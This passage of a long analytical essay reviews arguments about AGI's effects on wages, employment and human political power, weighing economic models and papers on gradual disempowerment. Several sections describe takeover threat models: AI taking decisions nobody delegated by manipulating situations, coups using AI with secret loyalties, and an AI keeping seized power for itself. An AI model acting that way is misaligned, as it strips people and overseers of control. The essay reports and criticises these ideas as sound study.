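Recent prices suggest that such a gap could close quickly. *Economic impact of AI*, a page of reports by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $400 machine would cost about $31 after one year and less than $3 after two. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model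 at once, or billions of copies of efficient open models. The upper estimate for frontier models is about the size of the American labour force.

However, the benchmarks behind the price figures cover mathematics, science and games of skill, not everything a bookkeeper does in a week. A copy of a model that can run for an hour may not be able to do an hour of anyone's job. Cheap computing seems a fairly safe assumption for work that AI can already do well, but other work can't be priced yet because no AI can do it well.

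### How low pay could go

None of these models predicts that people will earn too little to live on. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett argues that this could happen. He guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level (the minimum needed to stay alive) before 2045, and about a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. By AGI he means technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones.

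His argument starts from a standard production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from what it puts in:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Output, Y, depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital (K) and land (W). The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Because a is less than 1, adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. An AGI that can do any job counts as extra labour, and firms can add more of it as fast as they can build the hardware.

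Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AGI multiplies the labour supply by ten. If capital and land stay the same, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by about 21 per cent, because the amount of land has not changed. Technology would have to improve by about 26 per cent to offset that fall.

Barnett accepts that technology may well improve by much more than that. AGI could speed up invention, and wages could stay high for many years after firms adopt it widely. But he argues that this cannot last, because invention must slow down at some point. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down as AGIs multiply.

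In an economy of humans, if wages fall below subsistence, workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. With AGIs, wages can stay below subsistence, because AGIs can keep working for little more than the cost of their energy. Barnett imagines them bidding up the price of land until it is too expensive to grow food on. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but he points out that this guarantees them only some kind of work, and the wage could be too low to buy enough food.

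The argument about physical limits is the strongest part of the case, but it gives little support to either date, because an economy could be very far from those limits in both 2045 and 2125. The 1 in 3 chance therefore has to rest mostly on the short-run worry that firms will add AGIs much faster than anyone can build railways and factories for them to work with. Barnett thinks invention could outweigh that shortage for years, which makes 1 in 3 look high, though he calls it "somewhat low". He also allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. His figures are one person's guesses, and he doesn't separate the chance that AGI arrives from the chance that wages then collapse.

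They are also guesses about wages alone. Barnett is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they could have income from investments, government or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial reason to find the prospect attractive.

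### Labour's share by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy up to the start of 2030. In the model, AI can take over tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 per cent of workers, but it does not directly affect other workers, such as builders and electricians.

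In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 per cent of all tasks in the economy by 2030, or almost half of today's cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity on those tasks, does nine-tenths of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. The table gives the results for all three scenarios, with GDP and wages compared to a path without AI.

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
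|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, the average wage is higher than it would have been without AI. Labour's share falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. The owners of capital get the whole gain, and their income is 81 per cent higher. The total pay of people in cognitive occupations is 31 per cent lower, because fewer of them have jobs and those jobs pay less.

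A short approximation shows why the average wage can rise while machines take over so much work:

change in wage ≈ m × d × a − ⅔ × (rise in the cost of capital)

Here m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the share of that work for which people actually use it, and a is the productivity gain. In the substantial scenario these are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 (a gain of about 57 per cent, on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses). Multiplying them gives a wage increase of more than 5 per cent. But automation would also increase the demand for machines, which would make capital more expensive and cancel more than half of that wage gain.

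The result for wages therefore depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. If adding capital is much harder than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 per cent below the path without AI. If investors supply unlimited capital at the old rate of return, it ends up 30 per cent above that path. Labour's share falls in both cases, to 41 and 49 per cent respectively, so if one accepts the extreme inputs, the model's result for the share is more robust than its result for wages.

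The split between lower pay and lost jobs is also uncertain. If wages in cognitive occupations could adjust immediately, they would fall by 42 per cent, but unemployment among those workers would be under 3 per cent.

The model may underestimate the harm to workers for another reason. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from supply alone. When many people lose their incomes, they spend less, which causes others to lose their jobs. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral.

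Anthropic sells the technology that would do the work, and it benefits if investors and customers believe AI could soon do half of all office work. The paper's estimate of how many tasks AI affects today relies on data about the use of Claude, Anthropic's own model, and the researchers also used Claude to help with the research and writing. They say the views are their own, and they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and one of the authors, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios are "not predetermined". The extreme scenario is best read as a calculation of what would follow if AI spread as fast as it assumes. Korinek is an author of this model and of the 2017 and 2024 models, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

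The paper leaves out robots. The one-third rise in pay for builders, electricians and other workers outside the cognitive occupations depends on machines being unable to do their jobs. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they doubt that this assumption will hold for longer. In the ten-task example, physical work is the tenth task. As long as people must do it, office workers can lose a great deal while human labour in general keeps much of its value, and those who can retrain can move into physical jobs.

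Wages would collapse across the whole economy only if robots were both capable and cheap. Barnett includes such robots in his definition of AGI. Korinek and Suh expect recent progress in AI to reach manual jobs as well, though they note that physical tasks that feel effortless to people can take a machine a great deal of computing. The falling price of AI that works with text is a poor guide to the price of a machine that can rewire an old house, which also needs a body that somebody has to build and maintain. The assumption that robots will be capable and cheap has less support in these models than any other assumption behind the pessimistic case.

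## The pessimistic case about power

Barnett expects people to live on investments and government payments after wages collapse, but both need protection. A share is worth little if the courts stop enforcing its owner's rights, and a government that pays everybody an income can stop paying it. The pessimistic case about power is that people whose work nobody needs would gradually lose the ability to protect themselves, even if nobody set out to take it away.

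### Six claims

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in six claims. A version appeared later that year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a kind of paper that argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment.

They begin by claiming that economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They call a system "aligned" to the extent that it does so, but don't claim that today's systems are just.

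Their second claim is that two things keep these systems aligned. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work and thought. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and keep people reasonably content, whether or not it holds elections. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has been without it.

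The third claim is that AI would remove the need for people and so weaken their deliberate influence too. If a government wants to cut dockworkers' pensions, the dockworkers can vote against it and close the port. Once machines run the port, the dockworkers can still vote, but a strike no longer stops any ships, and a union whose members have no wages can't pay for much of a campaign.

Fourth, economies and governments already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as making online content addictive, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Fifth, the systems affect one another, so a company can use money to gain political influence, then use that influence to make more money. The sixth claim is that if several systems drift away from what people want at the same time, people will probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes",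 and perhaps unable even to feed themselves. Kulveit and colleagues think this could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently destroys humanity's potential.

People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The argument depends mostly on the idea that people are protected by their usefulness, which AI would end. That is a much better reason to expect a loss of influence than to expect starvation or extinction, since people could matter very little and still be cheap to feed. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability of their own. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, but he presents this as a personal belief.

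### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, household spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and most people get the money they spend by working. If AI did the work, firms would have less reason to make what people want and more reason to supply whoever had the money, such as other firms or AI systems with budgets. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that grows quickly and looks healthy while most of its activity goes into building computing infrastructure for purposes no person understands. People might still live comfortably in it. In a worse version, entertainment might stay cheap, but people make up so little of the market that firms stop maintaining the supply chains for necessities.

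People might also stop preparing for work before AI could do it. A student who expects software to do accountancy in ten years has little reason to train as an accountant, and firms have little reason to train her. The resulting shortage of good accountants would give firms another reason to buy the software.

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a kind of evolution in which ideas and customs spread from person to person. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, which has limited how harmful a lasting belief can be. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such a belief in circulation whatever happened to its human followers. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts ended up in the text on which companies trained later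 models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, as they admit, and the process relied on people to post the conversations. Sydney shows that material made by AI can feed back into AI, which is much less than showing that culture could continue without people.

A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army and police. If its revenue came mainly from AI companies, it would resemble a rentier state, which is funded mainly by a resource such as oil rather than taxes on its people's work. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with autonomous weapons wouldn't need soldiers to do it. Surveillance could help it stop a protest before the crowd gathered. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing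 law means.

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not correct one another, because a remedy in one often moves the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the government instead of the market, and the government no longer depends on their taxes. If the government polices manipulative AI content, it gains control over what people hear. Giving voters more direct power would restrain the government, but it would also help anyone who can use AI to sway voters. These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that the remedies would fail. Pensioners already live partly on money from the state without working, and politicians in democracies rarely ignore them.

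### The cost of holding back

Kulveit and colleagues expect anyone who keeps people in charge to be at a competitive disadvantage, in business as well as in war. A company whose managers review every AI decision will be slower than a rival whose managers don't, and investors may prefer the rival. Employers must also follow minimum pay and safety rules and make social security contributions for their workers, while few comparable rules apply to AI.

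Governments could change that, or require a person to approve important decisions. But the more such a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it, so Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. If only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies might be those whose citizens had the least say. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the argument and writes that he knows of no good solution.

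Competition is less severe in some fields than the argument implies. An airline can afford a second pilot if the law makes its rivals pay for one too. Countries have no government above them to enforce a shared rule, so the argument is more convincing for armies than for airlines. The argument also depends on human checks costing more than the mistakes they prevent. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is much less obvious for the systems companies use now.

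### Handing over decisions

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning wages or taxes. In its scenario, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most decisions where competence matters, as they may soon hand over driving. The systems may also take over decisions that nobody gave them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate the situation. People then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human standards. AI that was merely cheaper or faster than people might have the same effect.

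The main counterargument, which AI Impacts lists on the same page, is that people already use software far superior to them without seeming to lose power. Drivers who let a navigation app choose the turns still choose the destination. The page also quotes an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that suggests why more capable systems might be different. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. He has no adult friends to advise him, and he can't tell from interviews or references which applicants are honest.

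In the analogy, the child owns the company throughout, but he can't check anyone's work. The argument therefore assumes both that AI will do the work better than people and that people will be unable to check it. Its last step, that losing control would be bad for people, also needs support, because a future they don't control could still turn out well for them.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus more on incentives. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power, by voting or in other ways. For example, a government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Once AI can replace those workers, the government loses that reason to build schools. The name refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals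 to serve their citizens poorly, though such countries vary widely.

Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in large office-based companies. Firms would first hire fewer juniors, then dismiss the ones they have, perhaps during a recession. AI would then take over one level after another until only the top executives remained. In a few firms the board may replace even the executives, which Drago and Laine call their most speculative prediction. To the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that parents may well want them, but a government that earns nothing from educated children has no incentive to fund the school.

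That answer leaves out voting. Parents can vote for a party that promises a school, so parties have a reason to promise one even if it never earns the state any money. Drago and Laine think people without money struggle to make demands, and they expect AI and robots to replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in business. The curse would therefore take hold only if AI weakened elections as well as wages.

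### Ruling without soldiers or officials

A small group might seize power before elections weaken. *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a few people, or even one, could use AI to do this in an established democracy. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out his orders, and they can bring him down if enough of them refuse.

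Forethought thinks the people most likely to plot to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They could do without most human helpers if they had AI that surpassed the best experts in weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. The danger would be greater if AI workers obeyed the head of an institution regardless of its rules, if somebody had given them secret loyalties, or if only a few people had access to the most dangerous capabilities.

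Such a coup wouldn't require mass unemployment. AI would have to replace soldiers and officials, but bakers and nurses could keep their jobs. The plotters might not hold power for long, however. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI system with its own aims could then keep the power for itself.

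### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that "disempowerment" can mean. Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales was writing about AI systems that seize power, but his distinctions are also useful for thinking about a gradual loss of power.

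Bales points out that people must lose whatever power AI gains only if it is power over others. AI could gain the power to do things without people losing any of theirs. When a researcher cures cancer, for example, she gains wealth and her patients gain years of healthy life.

The argument for each kind of loss therefore needs extra premises. AI systems would have a reason to dominate people only if people were useful or dangerous to them. The systems would also have to be strong enough to control people, but not so strong that human work was worthless to them and human resistance was harmless. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and notes that it may not exist. Force would also have to work better than trade, because an AI system that can hire people has less reason to coerce them.

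Incapacitation doesn't need a Goldilocks zone, since AI could take the land and energy people depend on without having any use for the people. It does need AI with what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods and on a large scale. An example is making as much money as possible for ever, as opposed to advising on one share trade in the next minute. Disenfranchisement mostly needs such goals too, but it could leave people comfortable, perhaps running the Earth while AI ran the rest of the galaxy. Bales considers the existing arguments for these premises speculative and is sceptical that a takeover will happen.

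Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on some of the premises. Bales mentions that many AI systems with modest goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people, but he sets that possibility aside. Kulveit and colleagues describe something close to it. Their scenario doesn't require AI with boundless ambitions, but it does require competition strong enough to produce the same result. A coup by a small group requires neither, and it would take power from most people without taking it from humanity. By Bales's definition, humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised under a single human dictator, because a human would still shape the world.

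### Whether people would stop it

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of corporation for AI agents and addresses the worry that this would let AI control much of the economy. It argues that people who were losing their influence would presumably notice, and that they would keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax what AI earns and give the money to people who lost their jobs. Such a tax might do less damage than a tax on wages, because AI may not choose between work and leisure as people do.

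Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these gradual scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and the public does nothing. The Luddites broke machines, English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have demanded rules on AI. The skilled professionals whom AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than those labourers. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a worldwide loss less likely.

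Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend money to influence the law and public opinion, and they think AI could help governments contain a revolt. The historical examples are also weaker than they look. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, as Jedlička concedes, and a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Jedlička has good grounds for expecting conflict, but conflict would be much more likely to change the outcome if it came while employers and governments still needed people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, similarly urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to do so.

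Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that governments chase visible crises, neglect slow problems and lose the experts who could have taken decisions back from AI. In a simulation, the human capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a procedure for contesting AI's decisions. These figures come from equations Sahoo chose rather than from observations of any government, so they illustrate the argument but do little to support it.

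### Who would direct the machines

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that governments could lose interest in their citizens but doubts that everybody would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the leaders of a few dominant countries and AI companies will still direct them.

Kulveit and colleagues think AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee it closely. They also cite England's landed aristocrats, who owned a great deal at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were also people, so the example suggests that new owners may replace today's and gives no reason to expect a world without human owners. The post seems right that the argument that most people will lose power is much stronger than the argument that everyone will.

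AI might also give ordinary citizens more power. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* hoped for AI that would work like artificial legs, as part of the user, rather than carry the user about. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and Drago and Laine want AI that answers to individual users. There may be time to build such things, since *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone.

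A good assistant could explain the pension bill to a dockworker and help her organise opposition to it. But it couldn't make the government need her work, and the government would have assistants too, probably far more of them. Assistants could make votes and campaigns more effective, but they wouldn't replace the bargaining power she lost with her job.

### What would count against the argument

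In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth could mask a loss of influence and that elections could continue without meaning much. Rising incomes and regular elections therefore wouldn't refute their argument, and it is fair to ask what evidence would. A commenter on LessWrong wanted the paper to include more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

The paper proposes measuring things such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount AI spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. But Kulveit and colleagues don't name a level at which people would have lost too much, and they list that question among those that need research. High figures wouldn't by themselves show that people had lost too much. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability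 to change the rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back.

That definition suggests a test. Suppose a country lets AI set welfare payments, voters dislike the results, and the legislature takes the job back over the objections of the companies that sell the system. This would be evidence that people can recover lost influence, and stronger evidence the less the country still relied on human work. The claim about competition would look doubtful if firms that kept people in charge stayed competitive for years with rivals that no longer did.

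Drago and Laine suggest watching where a state's revenue comes from. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 2022. They expect the curse to take hold when budgets look more like Norway's, with about 30 per cent from oil, or Saudi Arabia's, with 75 per cent. But Norway's citizens have not lost their say, so a change in revenue would show at most that a government had less incentive to listen. The best evidence against both the curse and gradual disempowerment would be a state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies and still changed policy when its voters asked. Every government still relies on human work, so today's elections are weak evidence either way.

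## The optimistic case that people stay in work

Being useful protects people, and they would lose that protection only if employers and governments could do without their work. Many economists and computer scientists expect that to take decades, if it happens at all. They point out that organisations change slowly, and that people might still find work even if machines were better at everything.

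### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Arvind Narayanan leads a team at Princeton University that evaluates AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They mean that it will spread only as fast as organisations can change, not that its effects will be small. Narayanan compares it in scale to the industrial revolution.

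Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers improve the models' capabilities. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents. In the third stage, early adopters learn to use the products. Programmers, for example, began with casual experiments and later worked out stricter methods for software that has to be reliable. In the final stage, adaptation, whole organisations and industries rearrange themselves around the technology. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

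His main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove all the machinery through gears and belts. Owners first put electric power where the steam engine had been, with disappointing results. It took 40 years to work out that electricity can go wherever it is needed, so machines can be arranged in the order of an assembly line. Firms also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers.

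Narayanan applied this to jobs in a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because a breakthrough there completes only the first stage. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, machines take over tasks as soon as they can do them. If Narayanan is right, most people might go on working for years after AI becomes able to do every task. He still expects future jobs to be radically different from today's.

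Some evidence suggests that firms find AI hard to use. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School, working with the consulting firm Accenture, estimated that AI could already automate or assist with 41 per cent of work tasks. Yet he said in the Harvard Gazette article *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, perhaps because the data are faulty or nobody has trained the staff.

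Workers may also avoid relying on AI because of how it will make them look. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They knew an evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, the workers followed its recommendations less often and did measurably worse work.

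Neither obstacle looks permanent. Fuller expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive, and an employer who replaces the image sorters no longer has to worry about their embarrassment. New firms could also start without old habits. A Carnegie Endowment paper on the jobs debate reports that the most alarmed experts fear competition from businesses built around AI, which could speed up layoffs elsewhere. AI may also help firms adapt to it, whereas electric motors couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. The 40 years are therefore a reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a poor guide to how long adaptation will take this time.

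Narayanan makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes the possibility seriously but says he is "not particularly losing sleep over it". The exception matters a lot to anyone worried about superintelligence, because I. J. Good's argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, so their essay describes a world with advanced AI but without superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

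*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

### Why the worse cook still cooks

Even if every firm adopted AI at once, people might keep some work because of comparative advantage. Computing time used for one task is not available for another, so the owner of an AI system gains by using it where its advantage over people is largest.

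If an AI system can produce either 100 reports or 20 meals in an hour, and a person can produce either 1 report or 1 meal, the AI system is 100 times as productive at reports but only 20 times as productive at meals. It could write 5 reports in the three minutes it takes to cook a meal, while the person gives up only 1 report to cook a meal.

Suppose the AI system and the person each have one hour, and one meal is needed. If the AI system cooks it, the system has 57 minutes left to write 95 reports and the person writes 1, for a total of 96. If the person cooks, the AI system writes 100. The system's owner is better off buying the meal from her at any price below 5 reports. If several owners compete for her meals, she will get close to 5.

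Without AI, she could produce 1 report or 1 meal in an hour. She can now cook a meal and swap it for almost 5 reports, so her hourly pay has risen in reports and stayed the same in meals. If AI becomes twice as fast at both tasks, it still gives up 5 reports for each meal it cooks, and her pay in reports doesn't change. If it improves only at cooking, she earns fewer reports, but never fewer than the 1 she could write for herself. Her pay in goods that AI makes therefore need not fall, however good AI becomes.

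Her pay can still fall when measured in electricity or land, which AI needs too. Suppose the AI system uses 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity to make 20 meals in an hour, and competition forces its owner to charge only for that electricity. Each meal then sells for half a kilowatt-hour, so she earns that much for the one meal she makes in an hour, or 4 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. If her flat needs 3 a day, she has enough left for two meals.

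When AI becomes twice as fast on the same electricity, a meal is worth only a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. Her day's work then buys 2 kilowatt-hours, too little to run the flat, although she could still swap each meal for 5 reports.

A shortage of land can also take away the minimum she could count on, because she can't cook without a kitchen. If kitchens are scarce enough, a landlord will get more rent from someone who makes 20 meals an hour in one than from someone who makes 1. Barnett makes the same argument about a whole economy. He says comparative advantage guarantees people some work but doesn't guarantee that it pays enough to live on.

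### What Caselli and Manning proved

Two economists at the London School of Economics, Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning, asked when a new technology could harm the average worker or even every worker. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, compare economies that are alike except that one has better technology. In the simplest version, with one kind of good and one kind of worker, the total pay of workers is

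wL = Y − X − (r + δ)K

The wage is w, the number of workers is L, output is Y, the materials firms use up are X, and capital is K, which costs the interest rate r plus wear and tear δ.

In an economy that makes 100 units, uses up 10 in materials and pays 30 to the owners of capital, workers get the remaining 60. Suppose an invention raises output to 110 from the same inputs. As long as the interest rate doesn't change, competition stops the owners of capital from charging more than 30, so workers get 70. Firms may respond by buying more machines, but the owners of each extra machine earn only what it adds to output, so workers lose nothing.

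With many kinds of goods and workers, average real pay still rises if investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Caselli and Manning say that most data show investment goods becoming relatively cheaper. Even if they became relatively more expensive, at least one kind of worker must gain. If people can move freely between occupations, everyone gains, because pay gaps between occupations stay fixed and all wages rise together.

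Under these results, average wages can still rise while most workers lose, and some kinds of worker might find no employer at any wage. Caselli and Manning note that a government could tax the winners to compensate the losers, though it might struggle to win political support. In the published version, Caselli and Manning (2019) put the claim more cautiously, saying that new technology is "unlikely to cause wages for all workers to fall".

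They also left out the transition from one level of technology to the next, which could be long. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) answer yes in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* Their model assumes that robots substitute for workers more easily than other machines do, and that only capitalists and skilled workers save. Automation raises growth but worsens inequality, and in their main version real wages fall at first. Both papers could be right, since the first compares the economy before and after the transition that the second models.

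The proof in *Robot Arithmetic* also depends on labour being scarce. Caselli and Manning accept that wages would fall to zero if firms could make robots as good as people, but they add that prices would also fall to zero in a competitive economy, producing "total abundance". However, the cook's electricity wouldn't become free while machines competed for it. Elsewhere, they concede that the gains could go to the owners of another scarce input, such as a rare earth needed for robots, rather than to workers. If firms can build such robots and some inputs stay scarce, the result is close to the collapse in wages that Barnett describes. The paper is reassuring about technology that still needs people, but much less so about superintelligence combined with capable robots.

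### New kinds of work

Caselli and Manning's results don't depend on anyone inventing new jobs, but the historical record suggests that people do invent them. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shares Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that technology also creates tasks for people. He calls the process an "automation-reinstatement race", according to Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought*.

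Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, cited the work of Autor and his co-authors in a July 2026 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite (Ep. 286)*. He said that about 40 to 50 per cent of the work people do in the United States today is related to new tasks, and that these tasks explain much of the growth in wages after the Second World War. A forecast made in 1945 that counted only the jobs machines would destroy would therefore have missed almost half of today's work.

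His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, objected that the new tasks often come from machines and computers, so it makes little sense to contrast them with automation. Acemoglu agreed about their source but worries that firms may automate old tasks faster than they create new ones, as he thinks American manufacturers did with robots.

AI has already created one new occupation, training AI. The company Mercor has a network of more than 100,000 freelancers, including doctors, winemakers and music producers, who do this work. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu* reports that Acemoglu thinks such jobs will be few compared with the number of people AI replaces. They also have a weakness as a long-term career, because a winemaker who does the job well improves the AI's knowledge of wine.

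People who lose jobs may have a hard time even if enough new ones appear. Doug Elmendorf, a former head of the US Congressional Budget Office, told Harvard Gazette that significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades, but that most of those affected will find new work. In one of four scenarios he modelled with two colleagues, 3 million Americans, about 2 per cent of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. They compare this with the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s, which cost 1.5 to 2 million jobs and devastated many manufacturing towns.

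The labour economist Guy Berger also expects plenty of disruption without lasting mass unemployment. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) thinks more of this disruption will happen within jobs than between them, as the skills a job requires change. He complains that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output would be for. That is a fair question, though Kulveit and colleagues suggest that firms and AI systems could buy much of the output from each other. Berger advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

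None of this shows that people would get the new work if a superintelligence could do it too.

### Wanting a person to do it

Some customers want a person even when a machine does the job better. The AI system in the cooking example can make 20 meals an hour, but none of them are cooked by a human. If diners care about that, the price of the machine's meals no longer limits what the cook can charge.

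*Will I still have a job* argues that AI could make this kind of demand more important. Once AI has made every product equally good, products differ in their social and emotional value, which often depends on a person. People pay to watch concerts and Olympic races even if a model could generate the same song and a robot could run faster.

How far this goes beyond music and sport depends on why people object to AI. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School studied that question in a working paper, "Performance or Principle". According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they tested the idea that better and cheaper AI should lead to widespread automation. People may object on grounds of performance, because they think AI does the job badly, or on principle, because they think a person ought to do it however well AI performs.

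Friis and Riley found that AI's performance matters more to people than ethical objections. Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) explains that people resist AI because they doubt it can do the work, not because they think it devalues human labour. This weakens the hope that public opinion will protect most jobs. A patient who refuses an AI doctor because she thinks it makes mistakes loses that reason once it makes fewer mistakes than a human doctor.

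The finding allows for exceptions. In the business school's article of the same name, Riley warns companies that giving certain tasks to AI may put off employees and customers, even if the AI outperforms people. But the study was about whether people accept automation, not how much they will pay to avoid it. Someone may prefer a human waiter and still choose an automated restaurant that charges half as much.

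Demand for human service also has to come from people with money. If cooks, musicians and carers sell mainly to one another, they can all stay busy, but as a group they can't buy electricity or land from outsiders. They need customers who own those things or have income from elsewhere. The preference for human service could therefore support many good jobs if ownership is widespread, but otherwise workers could depend on a few rich customers.

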